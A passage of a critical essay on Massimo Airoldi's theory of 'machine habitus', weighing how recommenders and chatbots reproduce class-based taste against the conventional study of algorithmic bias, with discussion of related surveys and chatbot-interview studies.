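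Airoldi describes a second route to inequality. Rödl reports that in the book algorithms can create social boundaries both directly and by changing people's economic, cultural or symbolic capital. The 2023 chapter lists systems that score borrowers and screen job applications, which affect people's resources regardless of their taste in music. The direct route is much easier to document, but evidence for it doesn't support the argument about taste. The book's examples can easily leave readers thinking that it does.

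### Determinism and resistance

Critics have long accused Bourdieu of leaving people no way to escape their upbringing, and adding algorithms to his theory might seem to make escape even harder. Silva worries that Bourdieu's habitus resembles a "print" with little possibility of change, and that Airoldi spends too little time on such objections.

In the interview with Rannisto and Tikka, Airoldi says the answer depends on which of Bourdieu's books one reads, since *Outline of a Theory of Practice* leaves much more room for improvisation than *Distinction*. Habitus makes some lives more likely than others but does not dictate them. He also draws on the French sociologist Bernard Lahire, who showed that people pick up dispositions in many social settings, and that these can change and conflict. The dancer's daughter might learn one way of listening at home and another at university. Airoldi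 says the same is true of machines, which also make naive mistakes. People also have friends and families, so an algorithm cannot manipulate them as if each were alone with it.

Some users go further and use the algorithm for their own purposes. Airoldi and Rokka describe Italian pop fans who worked out that Twitter's list of trending topics responded to bursts of activity. They retweeted the same hashtags together, which pushed their idols up the Italian list and then the global one. In 2015 the Swedish artist Johanna Burai noticed that a Google image search for "hand" returned only white hands. She spread pictures of black hands across the web with the help of well-known sites and news outlets, and within months these pictures topped the results.

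Burai's campaign is hard to place among the four outcomes. It changed what everyone saw, as reconfiguration does, but it came from a user rather than from Google, which had not altered its goals. Airoldi and Rokka also acknowledge that resistance takes digital skills that many people lack. If those skills come with education, the people best able to escape an algorithm's influence may be those who already have the most cultural capital.

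What users can do also depends on the design of the platform. Rödl notes that the book contains little about affordances, the actions that a design makes easy or hard, and that the term is missing from the index. Silva does cite a passage on how platforms "modulate possibilities of action", but the book seems to make little use of the idea. This is a gap because the same listener and the same model could produce different feedback loops under different designs. If a service plays the next song automatically, a listener who does nothing has accepted the recommendation, and the system may record this as a sign that she liked it. If she has to press a button to play the song, doing nothing may instead be recorded as a lack of interest. Airoldi is well aware that design affects behaviour, and in the 2022 conversation he compares endlessly scrolling feeds to slot machines.

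### Can the theory predict anything?

A theory that allows algorithms to preserve, mix or shift social distinctions can accommodate whatever researchers find. Airoldi is open about this. He said in the same conversation that the effects of a feedback loop "cannot be predicted a priori very much", and in his 2023 chapter he leaves open whether machine learning will reinforce or transform the social order. Rödl quotes him calling the four outcomes "no more than static approximations".

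The main difficulty is judging alignment. If the rap fan comes to love the ballad, the service may have nudged her, or the ballad may have suited her dispositions all along and the service assisted her. To tell which, a researcher has to measure alignment before seeing how she reacts, for example by how much the ballad differs from everything she has played in the past year. Otherwise, calling the outcome a nudge or assistance only redescribes it.

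With such a measure, the theory makes at least one testable prediction. Nudging and misunderstanding both begin with a suggestion that doesn't fit, but they differ in information asymmetry. So the same ill-fitting suggestions should change the tastes of people who know little about the recommender more than the tastes of people who understand it. Researchers could explain to half of a group of listeners how the system chooses songs and what the company gains from it, give everyone the same unfamiliar music, and compare what the two halves play a few months later.

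## Why Airoldi looks beyond algorithmic bias

Most research on algorithms and inequality starts with algorithmic bias rather than taste. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or unequal outcomes that disadvantage a group. A well-known case is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants as a higher risk than comparable white defendants.

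Airoldi doesn't dispute findings like this, but he thinks they cover too little. He tells Rannisto and Tikka that biases are only the tip of a cultural iceberg, and that he calls the whole iceberg machine habitus. Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data produce bad results. Airoldi would replace this with "Society In, Society Out", which implies that better data wouldn't solve the problem, since even perfectly accurate data would record a society divided by class.

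He adds that the same culture makes these systems useful. It lets a program translate a book without understanding the language, or recommend music to experts without knowing any musical history. A language model learns that "nurse" often goes with "she" in the same way it learns that "strong" goes with "coffee", though researchers pay attention only to the first association, which they call a bias.

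In the conversation from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, Airoldi says that for sociologists, studying only bias in algorithms would be like studying only people's prejudices and stereotypes. Sociologists also study how people eat, dress and furnish their homes, and Bourdieu found class differences in all of these. The comparison is a good argument about what sociologists should study, but it is less help to someone deciding what to fix, because it is easier to see how a prejudice might be morally wrong than how a preference in furniture might be.

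### A fair recommender that keeps listeners apart

Suppose a streaming service has two groups of listeners, divided largely by class. In this example, which uses invented numbers, people in the first group like 80 per cent of the Neapolitan pop they hear and 20 per cent of the Bach. For the second group, the percentages are reversed. If the service sends the first group only the pop and the second only the Bach, both groups like 80 per cent of what they hear. If it sends everyone an equal mixture, both like 50 per cent.

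Both recommenders serve the two groups equally well, so an auditor who compares error rates will pass them both. She will probably prefer the first, since it is more accurate for everybody. But the first never recommends Bach to the dancer's daughter or Neapolitan pop to the lawyer's daughter.

Bias researchers have a measure that would detect this, demographic parity, which requires a system to give an outcome to every group at the same rate. The first recommender fails it because only one group gets Bach. Parity makes sense for jobs and loans, which nearly everyone wants, but it seems strange to demand it for music that most of the first group dislikes. To call the separation a harm, a researcher would also need to show that differences in taste lead to differences in resources, which Airoldi's own evidence does not establish.

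### What Airoldi takes from Noble and Eubanks

Airoldi's main predecessors on this subject are Safiya Umoja Noble (*Algorithms of Oppression*) and Virginia Eubanks (*Automating Inequality*). In the same conversation, he credits both with helping him explain why algorithms matter socially. Noble showed that search engine results reinforce discrimination by race and gender. Eubanks studied the automated tools used to profile and police poor people.

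When Airoldi began to think about a book, most of what he could find on the subject was popular criticism by computer scientists and activists. He tells Rannisto and Tikka that Noble and Eubanks were the notable exceptions, but that they had not developed their interesting sociological ideas enough theoretically. Judging by his own theory, he thought their work lacked a general account of how culture gets from people into a system and back again, one that would apply to a playlist as well as a welfare office. In a passage Rödl quotes, Airoldi writes that concepts such as culture and socialization "open a whole new set of questions".

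The criticism seems a little hard on Eubanks. Her book is about poor people, so it deals with class inequality more directly than most of Airoldi's examples do. A theory that connects welfare decisions with playlists is more general, but the harm was already clear in the welfare decisions.

### Interviewing chatbots

In 2023 Airoldi predicted that researchers would soon interview machines and give them questionnaires. Rama and Airoldi later held 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion chatbot Replika. They asked the chatbots to play people in six occupational groups: highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, construction workers, computer scientists and hairdressers.

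Airoldi and his co-authors studied class because research on AI bias had paid it much less attention than gender and race. The class patterns they found in the characters' tastes depended partly on how the services were designed. This is plausible for Replika, because a companion app has a commercial reason to sound warm whatever job its character has.

Three chatbots and six occupations give 18 combinations, so there were only about two interviews for each. That is enough to notice a recurring pattern, but not to be confident that one chatbot treats class differently from another, especially as the same chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. Some of the occupations also differ in more than class. Most people imagine a hairdresser as a woman and a construction worker as a man, so a difference between those two characters may have more to do with gender. Comparing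 the humanities professors with the computer scientists is more useful because both are highly educated. A consistent difference in their tastes would suggest that the chatbots had learned to link taste to more than level of education.

More fundamentally, asking a chatbot to play a construction worker invites a stereotype, because the occupation is nearly all the information it has. A human actor with the same instructions might do much the same. The interviews are good evidence that the models have learned to associate tastes with classes, but they don't show that the models apply those associations when nobody has mentioned a job.

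Researchers at Penn State asked chatbots playing people of various backgrounds about their personal traits and skills, and compared the answers with those of real people from similar backgrounds. The chatbots used more of the stereotypical language that writers often apply to minority groups. One playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, natural hair care and social justice.

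That study concerned race. If the same is true of class, a chatbot's portrayal of a construction worker is a caricature, which would complicate "Society In, Society Out". The output would exaggerate society in a systematic way that researchers could measure as error, which is bias in the ordinary sense. Rama and Airoldi themselves describe their article as a sociological perspective on bias, so in practice Airoldi has extended the concept to class rather than abandoned it.

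### What people of different classes ask

The interviews do not show how chatbots affect the people who use them. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) provide some evidence about users. They surveyed 1,000 people, nearly all of them native English speakers in Britain and the United States, and collected 6,482 prompts that participants said they had given to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and the researchers treated steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

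People higher on the ladder used chatbots more often, and more for work, study, writing and coding, while people lower down used them more for entertainment, general conversation and general knowledge. Bassignana and colleagues call the associations with frequency and tasks strong, but this mostly reflects the size of the survey. Their figures give a Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.18 for frequency and 0.10 for tasks, and both are modest. The statistical test also assumes that every answer is independent, but participants could tick several tasks each.

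Lower-class participants also wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words, against 22.3 for middle-class and 18.4 for upper-class participants. Upper-class wording was slightly more abstract, averaging 2.57 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), against 2.66 for the lower class. Lower-class users included greetings and similar phrases in 6.3 per cent of prompts and upper-class users in 4.3 per cent. The researchers list this difference among their findings in the paper's abstract, but it was not statistically significant.

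They also trained a simple program to guess a person's class from the words of a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance across the three classes. Always choosing the largest class scored 25, but guessing at random in proportion to class size would score about 33. So prompts carry faint traces of class.

The subjects of the prompts show class more vividly. One lower-class participant asked how to reduce a debt, while one upper-class participant asked how long to invest for and another wanted a wine to go with tuna belly. The researchers selected these examples, which reflect what people can afford as well as what they like.

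The participants were paid online workers, who are probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and some may have had a chatbot invent their prompts. People also tend to place themselves near the middle of a social ladder. Still, the survey supports Airoldi's view that users bring their social position to a machine without stating it. It also suggests that chatbots could widen inequality without bias or machine habitus. People who are already ahead will gain more from a helpful tool if they use it more often and for work, even if it treats everyone identically.

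Neither study measured whether chatbots give worse answers to some classes than to others. Researchers could test this without asking for a persona. They could take a request that people of all classes make, such as help with a cover letter, and write it in the style typical of each class while keeping the facts the same. Employers could then rate the chatbots' letters without knowing which request produced them.

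### Why a reputation for neutrality matters

Airoldi thinks that no algorithm is neutral, though talk of removing bias can suggest that what remains is neutral. He also thinks that the belief in neutral algorithms has effects of its own. In his 2023 chapter, he discusses computational authority, the power that people grant to a machine's conclusions because they trust calculation. He traces this trust to Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who hoped to settle disputes by calculating the answer.

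Airoldi (2024), in *Teorie e dimensioni del potere algoritmico, tra agency e dominio*, reports wide agreement among critics that automating an inequality also makes it harder to see. A loan applicant rejected by a bank clerk can ask him why, and may suspect that he disliked her accent, but the same decision looks like a measurement when it is based on a score. Sociologists call this reification, which happens when people forget that a social arrangement is social and treat it as a plain fact. Airoldi's example is Noble's work on search engines, whose users took discriminatory results to be neutral and authoritative. Another is predictive policing, where a model that learns from police reports can amplify the prejudices in them, which the police then receive as statistics.

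Calculation doesn't always deserve this trust. When Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS in 2018, people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as the program. Accuracy doesn't make a system neutral either. In 2017 Channel 4 News found that Amazon was recommending the other ingredients of a homemade bomb to people who looked up one. The recommender had correctly identified what customers bought together. Amazon said it filtered its suggestions with a list of forbidden terms, and promised to update the list.

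But an algorithm's authority matters only when someone is free to ignore its result. An airline's pricing system can charge a customer more whether or not she trusts it, and Airoldi treats such cases separately, as opaque coercion. In the loan example, only the bank's belief in the result matters, because the applicant has no say.

It is also unclear how many people still believe that algorithms are neutral. Silva points out that criticism of the idea had become mainstream by 2022, through Noble's book and a Netflix film that reached millions of viewers. Airoldi calls computational authority fragile, since obvious mistakes make people doubt it. Belief in neutrality also explains little about music. A rap fan accepts a recommended song because she likes it, and is unlikely to care whether the calculation was objective. The idea is much more useful for explaining credit scores and search results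 than the taste boundaries Airoldi has studied most.

People who audit algorithms may nevertheless face a risk. The recommender that kept the two groups of listeners apart would pass a test of equal accuracy. If the service then advertised it as free of bias, the test would have added to the recommender's authority.

### Reasons to keep the concept of bias

To claim bias, a researcher has to specify which group loses, what it loses and what result would be acceptable. This is demanding, but it lets other people act on the claim. A lawyer can put the disparity before a court, and an engineer can change the system and check whether the disparity shrinks. The claim that a system contains culture is much harder to act on. By Airoldi's own account, every useful learning system contains culture, so a critic needs a further reason to object to one part of it and not another.

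Airoldi would presumably answer that he objects to the parts that help keep some groups below others. That is a good reason, but it is very close to the ordinary definition of bias, which already includes outcomes that disadvantage a group. He adds a wider search for those outcomes and an explanation of where they come from. Silva notes that the book does not dismiss research on bias, and the two approaches seem easy enough to combine.

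Airoldi has a better case on class. Discrimination law in Britain and the United States generally protects people on grounds of race and sex but not of class, so researchers who follow the law may overlook it. Developers of generative AI fine-tune their trained models using human judgements. *Autocompleting inequality*, which analyses developers' documents, finds that these judgements alter how the models reproduce inequality, and argues that commercial interests matter most in deciding the direction of the change. Companies have little reason to correct class stereotypes, because a chatbot that gives every construction worker the same taste in music probably won't cause a scandal, as one that insults a minority would.

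He also tells Rannisto and Tikka that computer scientists have had limited success in removing biases and in making systems explainable. His theory suggests why bias is hard to remove, since bias and competence come from the same data. This only rules out removing all the culture from a system, so Amazon can still filter out bomb ingredients and a court can still stop using a risk score.

### Machines that know less

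According to Rödl, Airoldi proposes at the end of *Machine Habitus* that learning systems should ideally be "ignorant". They would deal with people as equals and through exchange, as people deal with each other, instead of holding a great deal of information about users who know little about them. A recommender of this kind might keep no listening history, ask the listener what she wants to hear and tell her why it picked a song.

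This would reduce information asymmetry, so the listener would have more privacy and be harder to steer without her noticing. However, low asymmetry can also lead to misunderstanding, as it did when advertisers kept showing young women pregnancy tests. An ignorant machine would probably make more mistakes of that kind unless its users spent time correcting it. It would also still have learned from other people's data, so it could go on associating Bach with graduates without having any data on the listener herself.

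Airoldi's example of a better use of the technology is IAQOS, a chatbot that learned from the residents of one neighbourhood in Rome. In the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society conversation, he describes it as a collective memory that brought together the stories and sayings of people with similar problems. He believes artists, activists and researchers have shown that a different kind of AI is possible and relatively easy to build. A project like this changes who supplies the data and what the machine is for. It would do less about boundaries between neighbourhoods, since a chatbot that learned only from a rich district would presumably pick up that district's view of everyone else.

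Building one such chatbot is also much easier than changing the industry. Airoldi blames most of the problems with algorithms on companies that extract data for profit, and says he is very pessimistic about where this is going. A company that relies on advertising is unlikely to choose an ignorant recommender without pressure from governments or customers, because it would have to give up the detailed histories that make personalised advertising valuable.

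Even then, the remedy would leave much of the problem in place if Airoldi is right about its source. In the book's final chapter, he writes that the power behind people's digital lives ultimately comes from a hierarchical culture, and that code is only one of the places where it is found. A recommender that let the lawyer's daughter choose her music would still play her Bach, and the employer would still find her easier to talk to.
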